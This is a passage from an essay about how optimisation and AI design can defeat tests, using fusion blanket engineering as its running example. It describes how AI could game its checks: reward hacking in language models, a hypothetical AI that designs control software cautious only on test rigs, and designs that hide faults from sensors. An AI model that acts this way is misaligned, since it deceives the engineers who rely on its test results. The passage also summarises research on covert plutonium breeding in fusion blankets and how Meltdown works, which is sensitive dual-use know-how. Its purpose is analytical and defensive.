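Engineers have measurements only up to x = 0.5, where corrosion cancels just 2.5% of the benefit. That loss is easy to miss in the noise, so they fit a surrogate that predicts a benefit of x, which is almost perfect for every measured design. A search that can raise x as far as 4 will choose 4, where the surrogate predicts a benefit of 4 but the true value is −2.4. The true benefit peaks at about 1.2, when x is about 1.8.

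Two of the 2026 results discussed earlier seem to fit this pattern. The stellarator coils that Kaptanoglu and Gil optimised without a stress term would have bent badly, and many of the predicted crystals that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make probably failed because the predictions did not account for random mixing of elements. The coil result is stronger evidence because adding a stress term mostly fixed the problem. For the crystals, nobody measured whether the search had favoured compounds prone to mixing or whether such compounds are just common.

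Researchers have seen real performance fall as scores rise in language models, which are often trained with a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that real performance starts to decline once training has moved the model too far from where it began. One defence is to lower a surrogate's scores for designs unlike those in its data. This makes the search safer, but it also penalises the unfamiliar designs that people might have wanted an AI to find.

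### Designs fitted to the test rig

Testing on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but a search can also exploit incidental properties of the hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a chip with software-configurable connections. The algorithm scored every candidate by measuring it on a real chip (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

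The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone without a clock or any outside components. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) describes how it succeeded after thousands of generations, and how some parts that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential. A few of these had no connection that could carry a signal to the rest of the circuit. The circuit seems to have used physical effects in that particular piece of silicon, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The test results were real, but they all came from one small area of one chip.

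Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports a stranger case, in which an evolutionary algorithm arranged transistors to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The output did oscillate, but according to *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), the circuit was a radio receiver picking up a signal from a nearby computer, not an oscillator. It would have had nothing to receive in a room without such a signal. Exhaustive testing showed that a long track on the circuit board was serving as the antenna, according to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002).

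Bird and Layzell could solve the puzzle because they knew how radios work and could examine a cheap circuit for as long as they liked. A cooling channel that depended on some peculiarity of a test rig's pump would be much harder to explain, and because the channel had passed its test, the team might have no reason to investigate.

People produce the same effect without any algorithm. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Manufacturers improved their cars, and many earned good ratings. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating on that side. In the worst one, the barrier pushed the structure about 33 centimetres further into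 the cabin than it had on the driver's side.

The original test still worked in that drivers were safer. But it stopped being evidence about the untested side, because some manufacturers had strengthened only the tested side. Before 2012, an engineer could reasonably have assumed that a car's left and right sides were about equally strong.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests of its diesel cars by installing software that detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only then. The cars passed in the laboratory, but in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements in which one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2015 the company admitted installing the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

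Volkswagen's engineers acted deliberately, but a search could produce a similar result without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI designs a plant's control software as well as its blanket and is scored only on rig tests. If cautious settings improve the score and have no drawback on the rig, the search could produce software that is cautious only under conditions found on the rig. Engineers might notice this if they could read the software.

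### Tuning against the same test

A good test can also become unreliable if a team keeps reusing it. In machine learning, developers usually set aside some data, called the holdout set, to check a model after training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how this check fails when developers keep reusing the same holdout set.

One simulation used 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for the holdout, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Since the labels had nothing to do with the attributes, no method could predict them with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that happened to correlate with the labels and kept those whose correlation had the same direction in both sets. Combining the 500 strongest gave a measured accuracy of over 63% on the holdout set, although accuracy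 on new data would have been 50%.

The analyst used the holdout data only to check each attribute, not to train in the usual sense. Some attributes passed because they matched the holdout by chance, and together these matches looked like a real discovery. Something similar could happen if an AI revised a blanket 50 times using results from one rig. If one of the rig's temperature sensors read slightly low, revisions that moved heat towards it would look like improvements, even if nobody knew about the fault.

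Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If a result on the training data roughly agrees with the holdout result, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. In their experiment, this prevented the false discovery.

The method has limits even with plenty of data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set. The larger obstacle for a fusion team is the amount of data it requires. To answer m questions to within an error of τ, with a probability β of getting any of them wrong, the number of independent results has to grow at least in proportion to

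ln(m/β) / τ²

For 50 questions, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk, this comes to about 700, and the constants in the proof make it much larger. A team with a few blanket tests can't use a method like this.

### Rewarding the absence of visible problems

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that selection can damage the iterative design loop. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Developers can do this by fixing the errors or by stopping the software from reporting them. The second method improves the dashboard but leaves customers with the same problems. Over time more faults go unnoticed, so the company can't fix them.

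He thinks an organisation building advanced AI could do this by training away each problem it notices without dealing with the cause. He sees the same weakness in training an AI on human approval, because it selects for mistakes that people tend to overlook. By the same reasoning, an AI that scores better whenever engineers raise no objection would learn to produce designs with fewer visible faults, but not necessarily fewer faults overall.

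Suppose a blanket rig has temperature sensors at fixed points in the wall, and an AI revises the cooling channels until no sensor reads too high. A revision can pass this test by removing the hot spot or by moving it between two sensors. If nine out of ten designs that pass have only moved the hot spot, those nine still have one, and the engineers no longer know where it is.

Wentworth considers the objection that this argument proves too much, since real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that large organisations do hide problems at every level, often unintentionally, and that the public tends to find out only after a disaster. He says humanity has survived because it is hard to wipe out the species with 20th-century capabilities.

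His reply answers the objection where extinction is at stake. For a power plant the stakes are lower, and the more useful question is how often hiding a fault is easier than fixing it. His argument includes no estimate of this, and the nine in ten figure above is invented. Organisations also have other ways to find hidden faults. Someone could ask the executive's customers, who still know that the software fails. Similarly, a team could inspect the blanket with a thermal camera and keep the images out of the AI's score.

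### Which remedies work?

One option is to keep some tests secret. The crash tests of 2016 show that an unannounced test can reveal what the announced one has stopped measuring. But each result that gets back to the designer gives away some information about the test. Dwork and colleagues showed that if the designer has received k yes-or-no answers, the chance of a false pass rises by a factor of at most 2^k. After ten pass-or-fail results, that factor is 1,024, so a test that began with a one in 100,000 chance of passing a bad design by luck would still have no more than about a 1% chance. Sending the designer full sensor readings gives away far more, but engineers who learn only that a design failed have little to help them improve it.

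Some direct evidence supports testing under random or varied conditions. Thompson and Layzell later evolved circuits while testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, and obtained one that coped with those differences. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on real roads, where software has more trouble detecting a test. A blanket team could vary the coolant temperature, swap pumps, and use steel from different suppliers. This protects only against dependence on factors the team thinks to vary.

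A second simulator helps if its errors differ from the first's. In the example with 10,000 designs, the winner scored 5.4 but had a true quality of 2.7. A second simulator with independent errors would score it at about 2.7 and expose the overestimate. If 80% of the error variance came from assumptions that both simulators shared, the second would score it at about 4.9, and the team would probably take this as confirmation. Separately written fusion codes often rely on the same approximations and old measurements, so agreement between them may be weak evidence that either is right.

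Statistical correction works well where people have a lot of data. Mudd et al. (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their correction reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Meta can measure a great many results, but fusion developers have data on very few components that have been both simulated and built.

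Searching fewer designs takes less work, but only sometimes improves the result. Going from 10,000 designs to 100 lowers the winner's true quality from 2.7 to 1.8 with normal errors, but raises it from 1.1 to 1.6 with the rare bug. A team that doesn't know which situation it is in could search widely among familiar designs and admit only a few strange ones, planning to test each of those properly.

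I think the best of these remedies is to retest the finalists. Suppose the team tests the 100 highest-scoring designs again, with a new error of the same size, and chooses the one with the best average of its two scores. The chosen design's true quality rises from 2.7 to about 3.1, almost as good as if the team had tested all 10,000 twice. Its average score would be about 4.7, which is still too high because choosing the best average again favors designs with lucky errors. To get an unbiased figure, the team must test that design alone once more and accept the result without going back to try the runner-up.

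Engineers could do this with flow tests on small rigs, but it would be much harder with neutron tests because IFMIF-DONES will have room for very few blanket sections.

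## Can a failed test be diagnosed if nobody understands the design?

When a team retests its best designs, some of them will fail. Suppose an AI-designed blanket module runs well on a rig for four months, and then a detector picks up a coolant leak. The engineers shut down the rig and find a cracked weld. To diagnose the failure, they have the leak, the damaged module, and four months of temperature and pressure readings. After a worse failure, they might have only the readings and some melted steel.

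None of this shows why the weld cracked. The welder may have made a mistake, the coolant may have shaken the pipe, or a bend in the channel may have run too hot. A better weld would fix a welding mistake, but the team would have to add a bracket to stop the shaking or change the channel to cool the bend. If the hot bend is the cause and the team only rewelds the crack, the new weld will probably last about four months too. A repair can also hide the symptom, as when a design change moves a hot spot to a place with no sensor.

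Diagnosis greatly affects how much time a design needs. In the earlier estimates for a new blanket module, engineers who were poor at removing the causes of failure needed more than 50 times as much testing as engineers who were good at it.

### Finding a fault without a theory

Engineers can often find a faulty part in a machine they don't understand by swapping a suspect part for a good one and seeing whether the failure stops. With 1,000 suspects, testing one part at a time could take hundreds of tests. It is much quicker to replace half of the suspects at once and run the machine again. If the failure stops, the faulty part was among those replaced, and otherwise it is still in the machine. Each test halves the number of suspects, so n tests are enough for 2^n parts, and ten are enough for 1,000.

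Programmers use the same method on changes to a program. If yesterday's version worked and today's version, which has 1,000 changes, fails, they can find the harmful change by testing about ten of the versions in between. A team could do this with an AI's revisions to a blanket if it could build the versions in between.

Another method is to compare a unit that failed with one that works. During a test of a Saturn V rocket's first stage, leaking fuel caught fire and two engines were lost. The engineer Robert Biggs explains in NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2023) that a mechanic had fitted a hydraulic line over a cover that someone had left on the port. An inspector could find a fault like that by comparing the engine with a correctly assembled one, without knowing how a rocket works.

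Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. If they partly close a valve on a healthy rig and record every sensor's readings, they can recognise the same pattern later. This works only for faults that somebody thought of causing. Extra sensors can help with the others. For example, a thermometer on each bend of the blanket's channels would show directly whether that bend was too hot.

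All these methods are easier if engineers can reproduce the failure. If it happens in only one run in ten, there is a 35% chance of ten good runs in a row even after a repair that does nothing. The team would need 29 good runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

### Where these methods stop working

Swapping, halving and comparing all require a good version of the part. A team can compare one badly welded joint with the many good ones, but a design flaw is in every copy, so the team may have no working machine for comparison.

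Halving also requires a machine that can run with half of its parts removed or replaced. A tokamak can't hold a plasma without half of its magnets, so the team would learn nothing about the magnets by removing them. If the AI shaped each part to fit its neighbours, substitute parts could cause failures of their own. Parts can also affect one another in ways that no drawing shows, as in Thompson's evolved circuit, where unconnected components affected how the circuit worked.

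Interactions between parts can even make halving give the wrong answer. Suppose the failure stops only if the team replaces two particular parts together. At some point in the search, those parts will fall into different halves. The team replaces one half, sees the failure continue, and wrongly concludes that the parts in that half are fine. If the team realises its mistake, it may have to try replacing parts in pairs, and a design with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs.

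Ten tests can be too many even when halving works. Ten consecutive two-year irradiations at IFMIF-DONES would take up all the facility's planned years of experiments.

### The F-1 engine

Engineers at the American company Rocketdyne had to fix a flaw in the design itself when they developed the F-1 rocket engine. Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. Each burned refined kerosene and liquid oxygen, which entered the combustion chamber through holes in the injector, a metal plate about a metre wide.

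The F-1 engine had combustion instability, in which a pressure wave in the chamber makes the fuel burn unevenly and the uneven burning strengthens the wave. The wave spun around the chamber roughly 500 times a second, and its swings could exceed the chamber's average pressure. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that 20 of 44 injector tests in 1959 and 1960 became unstable.

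Rocketdyne had also fired a solid steel chamber for about half a second at a time. The first few firings showed some instability, which nobody properly explained, but later ones were stable and the company went ahead. Biggs points out that such tests could detect only an engine that was always unstable. When Rocketdyne ran complete engines at reduced thrust, about one test in ten became unstable, but an automatic cutoff stopped the engine each time, so engineers saw the problem mainly as a nuisance. At full thrust, the instability was far more violent. Bilstein, in *Stages to Saturn*, dates the first total loss of an engine to 28 June 1962. In all, 11 episodes at full thrust damaged engines, and three of them destroyed the engine.

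NASA and Rocketdyne responded with Project First, a programme that ran from October 1962 to September 1966. Engineers in the programme carried out about 2,000 full-scale tests, roughly ten a week, out of some 3,200 in the engine's development. They tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are metal walls that stick out from the injector's face and divide it into compartments.

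Waiting for each design to fail by itself would have taken too many tests. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 300 stable runs to show that a design becomes unstable less than 1% of the time. Testing 14 hole patterns this way would have taken 4,200 runs, more than in the engine's entire development. So the engineers set off a small bomb, with less than a gram of powder, inside the running engine. The explosion caused a pressure disturbance about as large as the average pressure, and they measured how long the engine took to recover. They could now learn how stable a design was from each firing, even if it would rarely have failed without the bomb. In early tests the instability could last more than 1.6 seconds. The engineers eventually required recovery within 45 milliseconds.

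Theory helped them decide what to change. Researchers at Princeton University had found that burning close to the injector, where oxygen vapour is unevenly spread, can sustain the spinning wave. Larger fuel holes produce slower jets and bigger droplets, which burn further away. The engineers tried larger holes on injectors with and without baffles:

| | Small fuel holes | Large fuel holes |
|---|---|---|
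| No baffles | Did not recover | Did not recover |
| Baffles | Did not recover | Recovered after 420 milliseconds on average |

An engineer who tried one change at a time, and undid each one that failed, would have rejected both. Baffles alone made the waves smaller but made spontaneous instability more frequent. The engineers found another interaction when they added a second fuel ring, which increased the pressure drop on the fuel side. This cut the average recovery time from 108 to 40 milliseconds with large holes, but with small holes the engine did not recover in either of two tests.

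They shortened the recovery further by changing the angles of the jets, such as by tilting the oxygen jets nearest the baffles, which cut typical recovery times from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. The design had passed its stability demonstrations by November 1965, and NASA reports that 65 of the engines later flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without combustion instability. Rocketdyne also completed the equivalent of 336 ground tests without a failure, having declared before each one that it would count. That gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the chance of failure in each test.

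The engineers never had a complete theory. Oefelein and Yang could offer only a hypothesis about how the baffles worked, and found no consistent connection between the number of compartments and the recovery time. Engineers had more success explaining the irregular surges that followed many of the bombs. They concluded that pressure waves were tearing pockets of fuel from the liquid film that cooled the chamber wall. When they cut the fuel in the film by more than half, the surges became much less common. But they never fully explained a weak 500-hertz oscillation, which they called buzz. In 1967 Rocketdyne's William Brennan acknowledged that the causes of combustion instability were still not completely understood.

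Nobody appears to have published a total cost for curing the instability. Bilstein mentions an additional $22 million contract in July 1964, but it also covered other hardware and services. A Rocketdyne phone book from the period listed 35 people in a group that worked only on the stability of the main injector. Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the engine, complained in 1962 that trial and error was slow and expensive, and that a cure for one engine usually didn't work on another.

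The F-1 is therefore good evidence that people can repair a design they only partly understand, but its engineers needed some theory, a cheap way to provoke the failure and a very large number of tests. A fusion developer who could run one integrated test a month would take about 167 years to run 2,000.

Rocketdyne dealt with another failure without finding its full cause. Vanes in the liquid oxygen pump broke and destroyed four engines, after 107.7, 109, 110 and 110.5 seconds of running. If such a failure were equally likely at any moment of a 165-second run, the chance of four happening so close together would be about 1 in 50,000. Yet two thorough investigations found no reason for the timing, and Biggs says the company attributed it to coincidence. Rocketdyne made changes to reduce wear and limited the pump's impeller to 3,500 seconds of ground testing. No flight engine ran for more than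 about 800 seconds in total.

A fusion operator could similarly replace blanket modules well before the age at which earlier ones failed. The operator would have to buy more modules and shut down more often. Early replacement would work only if the failures depended on age and the operator had seen enough of them to choose a safe limit.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The F-1 engineers at least knew what each part was for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much people could learn about a complex device if they had to work out what its parts did from experiments. They applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against how it actually works.

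They used a simulation that reproduced all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and could start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

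Transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game may happen to need a function that the others don't use while starting. If Donkey Kong is the only tested game that needs a certain transistor, many untested games might need it too. Someone who didn't know the chip might mistake it for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Other methods gave similarly limited results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of them directly controlled brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed others. Although Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could record everything, they did not recover the chip's organisation from the data.

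Repairing a device can be easier than understanding it. If one transistor in a chip breaks and only one game stops working, the removal experiment gives a technician a fairly short list of suspects, even if nobody knows what those transistors do. If all three games stop, the list has 1,560 entries, which is little better than the result of a single test that rules out half the transistors. The technician also needs an undamaged chip to experiment on, and a team whose design has never worked would not have one.

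A fusion plant is probably easier to investigate than a microprocessor in one respect. Engineers can recognise a pump or a pipe in an AI's drawings, and they know heat and coolant entering a module must go somewhere, so they could measure these flows to find which module was losing coolant. But a channel with an unexplained shape might affect flow, cooling and corrosion together, so removing or straightening it could stop the plant without showing which of these effects mattered.

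### Asking an AI for the cause

A team could ask the AI to diagnose its own design. The AI could suggest many possible causes in minutes, and it might recognise an interaction that people would miss. Studies of how well AI finds the causes of failures (root-cause analysis) have so far produced mixed results.

*Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) tested language models on industrial systems that combine machinery with computer control, including heating and ventilation equipment. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.51 out of 1 across several systems and measures. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) used industrial sensor data and found that most language models were no better than simple statistical rules at noticing abnormal readings. The rules also classified faults more accurately overall. The models tended to have higher precision (the share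 of reported faults that were real) and recall (the share of real faults that they found), but the differences were often small. Letting the systems learn continually brought little improvement. Newer models may do better.

Software is easier to study because it keeps detailed records of its activity, but diagnosis is difficult there too. In *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a system's accuracy rose from 23.75% to 48.25% over four versions. The largest gain came when its developers had it follow the chain of requests from one component to the next instead of starting from components with abnormal readings. An AI diagnosing a blanket could likewise follow the coolant through the pipes, if the drawings show every connection that matters.

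*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) shows why abnormal readings can mislead. The researchers studied 136 deliberately caused incidents in a software system. The faulty component was among those with abnormal readings in 99% of incidents, but it had the most abnormal reading in only 8%. The monitoring also flagged two components as slow in 97 to 98% of the periods with no fault, so a model needs a record of how the healthy system behaves. Engineers would have such a record for a blanket that leaked after four good months, but not for a prototype that failed on its first day.

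Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, asked six practitioners to rate an AI system's reports on two real test failures at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. They also ran the system 120 times to measure its cost, speed and consistency. Practitioners who know a product can often spot a bad explanation, but if nobody understood the design, their ratings would mostly measure how convincing the explanation sounds.

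The number of tests an AI needs can matter as much as its accuracy, so *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) measures how efficiently AI agents diagnose a simulated appliance as well as whether they succeed. A diagnosis that is right half the time is very useful if checking it takes an afternoon, but if checking it requires a two-year irradiation, each mistake costs about as much as a large research laboratory.

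### Predictions made before the next test

Jonas and Kording write that if someone could guess the right structure of a brain, testing the guess would be reasonably easy. An AI could supply such guesses about a failed design. (A later section covers the dispute over whether checking an AI's answer is generally easier than producing it.) The team would then ask the AI to predict the results of the next experiment, and would record the predictions before running it, because the AI can always fit an explanation to results it has already seen.

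Suppose the AI attributes the cracked weld to the hot bend and predicts that the bend will run 55 to 65 °C hotter than the channel on either side. The team measures a difference of 61 °C. This is good evidence for the AI's explanation because the team would have no reason to expect that difference if a badly made weld or a shaking pipe had caused the crack. A prediction that the bend will warm up as the power rises would be almost worthless, since that would happen whatever had cracked the weld.

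Bayes' rule shows how much a correct prediction is worth:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the explanation is right / chance if it is wrong)

Suppose the team gives the AI's explanation a 30% chance of being right. It thinks the predicted reading has a 90% chance of occurring if the explanation is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the reading occurs, the explanation's chance of being right rises to 79%. A second, independent prediction with the same probabilities would raise it to 97% if it also came true. If the first reading had been 90% likely whether or not the explanation was right, observing it would have left the chance at 30%.

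Wrong explanations, like inadequate designs, will sometimes pass by luck if the team tests enough of them. The team should therefore make the AI commit to one explanation, or count how many it has tried and require more correct predictions from the one that passes.

The F-1 engineers made one such prediction without an AI. They had tested injectors with liquid oxygen entering at 42 and 52 metres per second. They expected from the trend that the engine would consistently recover from a bomb in less than 10 milliseconds if the oxygen entered at more than 61 metres per second. They then tried 68.5 metres per second, and the engine recovered from each of six bombs in 14 milliseconds or less. The prediction was slightly optimistic, but the engine still recovered faster than it had with an earlier injector, which had slower oxygen and averaged 27 milliseconds.

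This success confirmed a trend but not a complete explanation of the instability, and it didn't show what else would change. The faster oxygen lowered the engine's performance and roughly doubled the pressure drop on the oxygen side. A team repairing an AI-designed blanket should therefore ask for predictions about both the fault and side effects, such as how a wider bend would change coolant flow elsewhere.

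Some predictions take too long to check directly, such as an AI's claim that a repaired weld will last ten years. The team can instead use the AI's explanation to predict something that changes sooner, such as the length of a crack after two months, and compare the repaired weld with an unrepaired one. A wrong prediction at two months would be enough to reject the explanation. A correct one would give the repair some support, but the team would still have to watch for slower kinds of damage that the explanation doesn't include.

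## What does a passed test leave unasked?

Engineers know that something is wrong when a test fails, but they may stop looking when it passes, even though the test covered only the questions that someone had thought of. A design can work exactly as promised and still have a property that its builders would have rejected if they had known about it.

### The fusion power generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), John Wentworth imagines such a case. He asks a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in his garage. He builds it, finds that it works as advertised, and shares the plans. Many people soon have cheap, clean power. But he never asked, "Can this design easily be turned into a bomb?" The model would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information. Someone eventually works out how to do it, and because the plans are already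 in wide use, anyone can then build a nuclear weapon at home.

The AI in this story has no hostile aims, and the generator has no defect. Wentworth could have tested every part separately, measured the radiation, and run the generator for ten years, and it would have passed. Those tests all check what the generator does when people use it as intended. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he accepts that building something can reveal a problem nobody had considered, but generally only if the problem occurs during testing.

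He concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on the user asking the right question. A table saw is tolerable because anyone can see how it might hurt them. People would want a powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask. He also argues that restricting an AI to reversible actions would not help much, because nobody can take back information once it is public. The owner of a dangerous power plant can shut it down, but cannot recall drawings that others have copied.

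### The medieval lord

Wentworth uses a story to argue that asking the AI which questions to ask won't help someone who can't judge its answers. A medieval lord has an enemy who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees a man run water through a heap of dung, add coal and brimstone to what comes out, and mix it all together. This looks odd to him, but no more dangerous than a religious ceremony. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. However long the two debate, the lord knows too little chemistry to judge which is right.

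He could answer his question by making some powder, but that test would be dangerous. He would be mixing explosives in his own yard, following a procedure he doesn't understand from an AI that may not be friendly.

A cautious lord following staged testing would start with a pinch of gunpowder. That would protect him, but it could mislead him. A pinch burned in the open flashes and smokes, so he might conclude that he had a good way to light fires and not learn that gunpowder explodes when confined.

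A fusion team is usually in a better position than the lord, because it can limit the harm a small rig could do even if it doesn't understand the design. The team would be closer to the lord's position if a design contained a compound whose reactions nobody had studied.

Wentworth argues that consulting an expert may not help the lord, because people who know little about a subject have trouble telling good experts from bad ones and may not notice that they have chosen badly.

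### Levers, accidents and misuse

One commenter on the generator story objected that nothing is guaranteed to be safe, so Wentworth needed to show that the risk was large. Wentworth replied with a story about a bomber whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. The fix was a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argues that a designer who deals with a hazard gambles once, instead of leaving users to gamble every time they use the product.

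The commenter answered that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and that they could keep falling towards zero. Such a decline would greatly reduce the total risk. If the chance of disaster is 1% in the first year and never changes, the probability of at least one disaster within a century is 63%. If each year's chance is instead 5% smaller than the last, the probability of ever having a disaster is only about 18%.

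But people learn from accidents they can see. Investigators could study the Comet because its cabins broke apart. People can't learn this way from a hazard nobody has noticed, and they would first learn of the one in Wentworth's generator from a bomb. The commenter's argument is therefore stronger for leaks and cracked welds than for hazards nobody thought to ask about.

A later comment in the thread compares a powerful AI to a cockpit with many switches. A certain combination extends the flaps, so people write it down. If one other switch is in the wrong position between four and five o'clock on a Thursday, the same combination also retracts the wheels. Nobody could find this by trying every combination, because thirty two-position switches have about a billion of them, and testing one per second would take 34 years.

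Another commenter argued that the generator story is about misuse and has little to do with misalignment, which is when an AI pursues aims its users do not share. Even a perfectly aligned AI could spread dangerous technology, so the remedy would be to restrict who can use the model and for what. Wentworth partly answers this with his levers, blaming the tool's design where others would blame its user, but he does not show that restrictions would fail. Restricting access is fairly practical for a fusion plant, because a plant costing billions would have few owners and inspectors could visit them all, whereas a garage generator could have millions of owners.

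A third suggestion was an AI that helps only once it believes the user understands the consequences. This could work even for an opaque design, because people can understand that a plant might make bomb material without knowing why its cooling channels double back.

### Plutonium in the blanket

A fusion plant cannot explode like a nuclear weapon, because its plasma holds very little fuel at any moment. But a commenter on Wentworth's story points out that bomb-makers need materials as well as a design, and a fusion plant could supply those. When uranium-238, the common form of uranium, captures a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, about 2 × 10^25 atoms, as a significant quantity, roughly enough for a first bomb. A plasma producing 1,500 megawatts of fusion power emits about 2 × 10^25 neutrons in ten and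 a half hours, although the plant needs most of them to breed tritium.

*Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) distinguishes between production at a secret plant, secret production at a known plant, and open production by a state that no longer cares about being detected.

Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, examined secret production at a known plant. They simulated a 1,500-megawatt plant with either a molten lithium and beryllium salt blanket or a liquid lead and lithium one. In their scenario, the operator adds millimetre-sized uranium particles to the liquid, filling about 1.3% of its volume, and later filters them out. After a month, the molten salt would contain 9.6 kilograms of plutonium and the lead-lithium 8.5 kilograms.

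The plant would run almost the same with the uranium as without it. Tritium production would fall by about 1%. Some of the uranium would split and raise the plant's power by as much as 6%, but the cooling system could probably handle that, or the operator could turn the plasma down. Someone who tested only whether the plant bred enough fuel and delivered its electricity would pass it either way.

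This is a modest use of the neutrons. Glaser and colleagues say such a plant could in principle make tens of kilograms a week, and slides from Princeton University (2025) cite the same earlier research for a figure of about 10 kilograms. Either rate would be several times the scenario's.

The researchers propose catching the operator with a one-tonne plastic detector 25 metres from the plant. When uranium splits, the fragments emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, and the detector would register a few of them. Phelan (2026) reports in *Fusion Power's Newest Problem Is People Secretly Making Nukes* that the team believes nobody can shield these particles or fake their pattern. The table shows how much plutonium an operator could have made if the detector found no sign of fission, allowing for a 1% false-alarm rate.

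| Days of monitoring | Lead-lithium blanket (kg) | Molten salt blanket (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 180 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 360 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 1,800 | 8.5 | 22.5 |

Longer monitoring can detect slower plutonium production, but it also gives the operator more time to produce it. After five years without a signal from a molten salt plant, inspectors still could not rule out enough plutonium for nearly three bombs. Using the detector alone, they can rule out 8 kilograms for at most 237 days with a molten salt blanket, compared with 1,609 days with lead-lithium. Molten salt is harder to monitor partly because its fluorine emits antineutrinos once irradiated.

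These results come from simulation. Nobody has measured the antineutrinos from uranium-238 split by fusion neutrons, so the team calculated them.

Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, studied open production in a smaller plant like ARC, with 500 megawatts of fusion power and a molten salt blanket. They found that a state could breed a significant quantity of bomb material in less than six months at full power by adding between 5 and 50 tonnes of uranium or thorium. Uranium dissolves in the salt, and the plant would probably already have salt-purifying equipment that the state might adapt to extract the bred material.

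They also found that enriching the blanket's lithium in lithium-6, the form that yields tritium most readily, substantially slows the production of bomb material. Glaser and colleagues found no further gain in tritium from enrichment beyond 20% in their molten salt blanket. So an AI scored on tritium and cost would have no reason to go higher unless someone had also asked it about weapons. A design with 20% enrichment and one with more could make the same electricity and pass the same tests.

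This case only partly supports Wentworth. Testing a fusion plant's power output would not reveal that it could make plutonium, but physicists worried about this decades before anyone could build such a plant. Ball and colleagues cite a 1981 study that considered how to keep a hybrid fission and fusion plant from producing bomb material. Physicists knew to ask because they knew that neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium, and the same question applies to any plant that burns deuterium and tritium, whoever designed it. The question is harder to answer for an opaque design, because the answer depends on details such as the coolant, the lithium and how easily material can be added and removed.

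### Spectre and Meltdown

Even though people designed computer processors, nobody asked the right question about their security in time. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two security flaws: Meltdown, which affected most Intel processors made since the mid-1990s, and Spectre, which affected processors from several companies.

Both flaws come from a technique that makes processors faster. A processor predicts which instructions it will need, carries them out early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. In Meltdown, an attacker's program tries to read a secret byte belonging to the operating system. The processor starts working with the byte before it has finished checking whether the program has permission. The program uses the byte's value, a number from 0 to 255, to fetch one of 256 locations in memory. The check then fails and the processor discards the results, but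 the fetched location stays in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The program then times how long it takes to read each of the 256 locations, and the fastest one reveals the byte's value.

Spectre also reads secrets from the cache, but the attacker manipulates the processor's guesses so that another program leaks its own data.

Manufacturers had tested these processors for years by checking whether they produced the right results, which they did even during an attack. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the flaws, because information leaked through how long memory accesses took, which the specification for a correct result did not cover.

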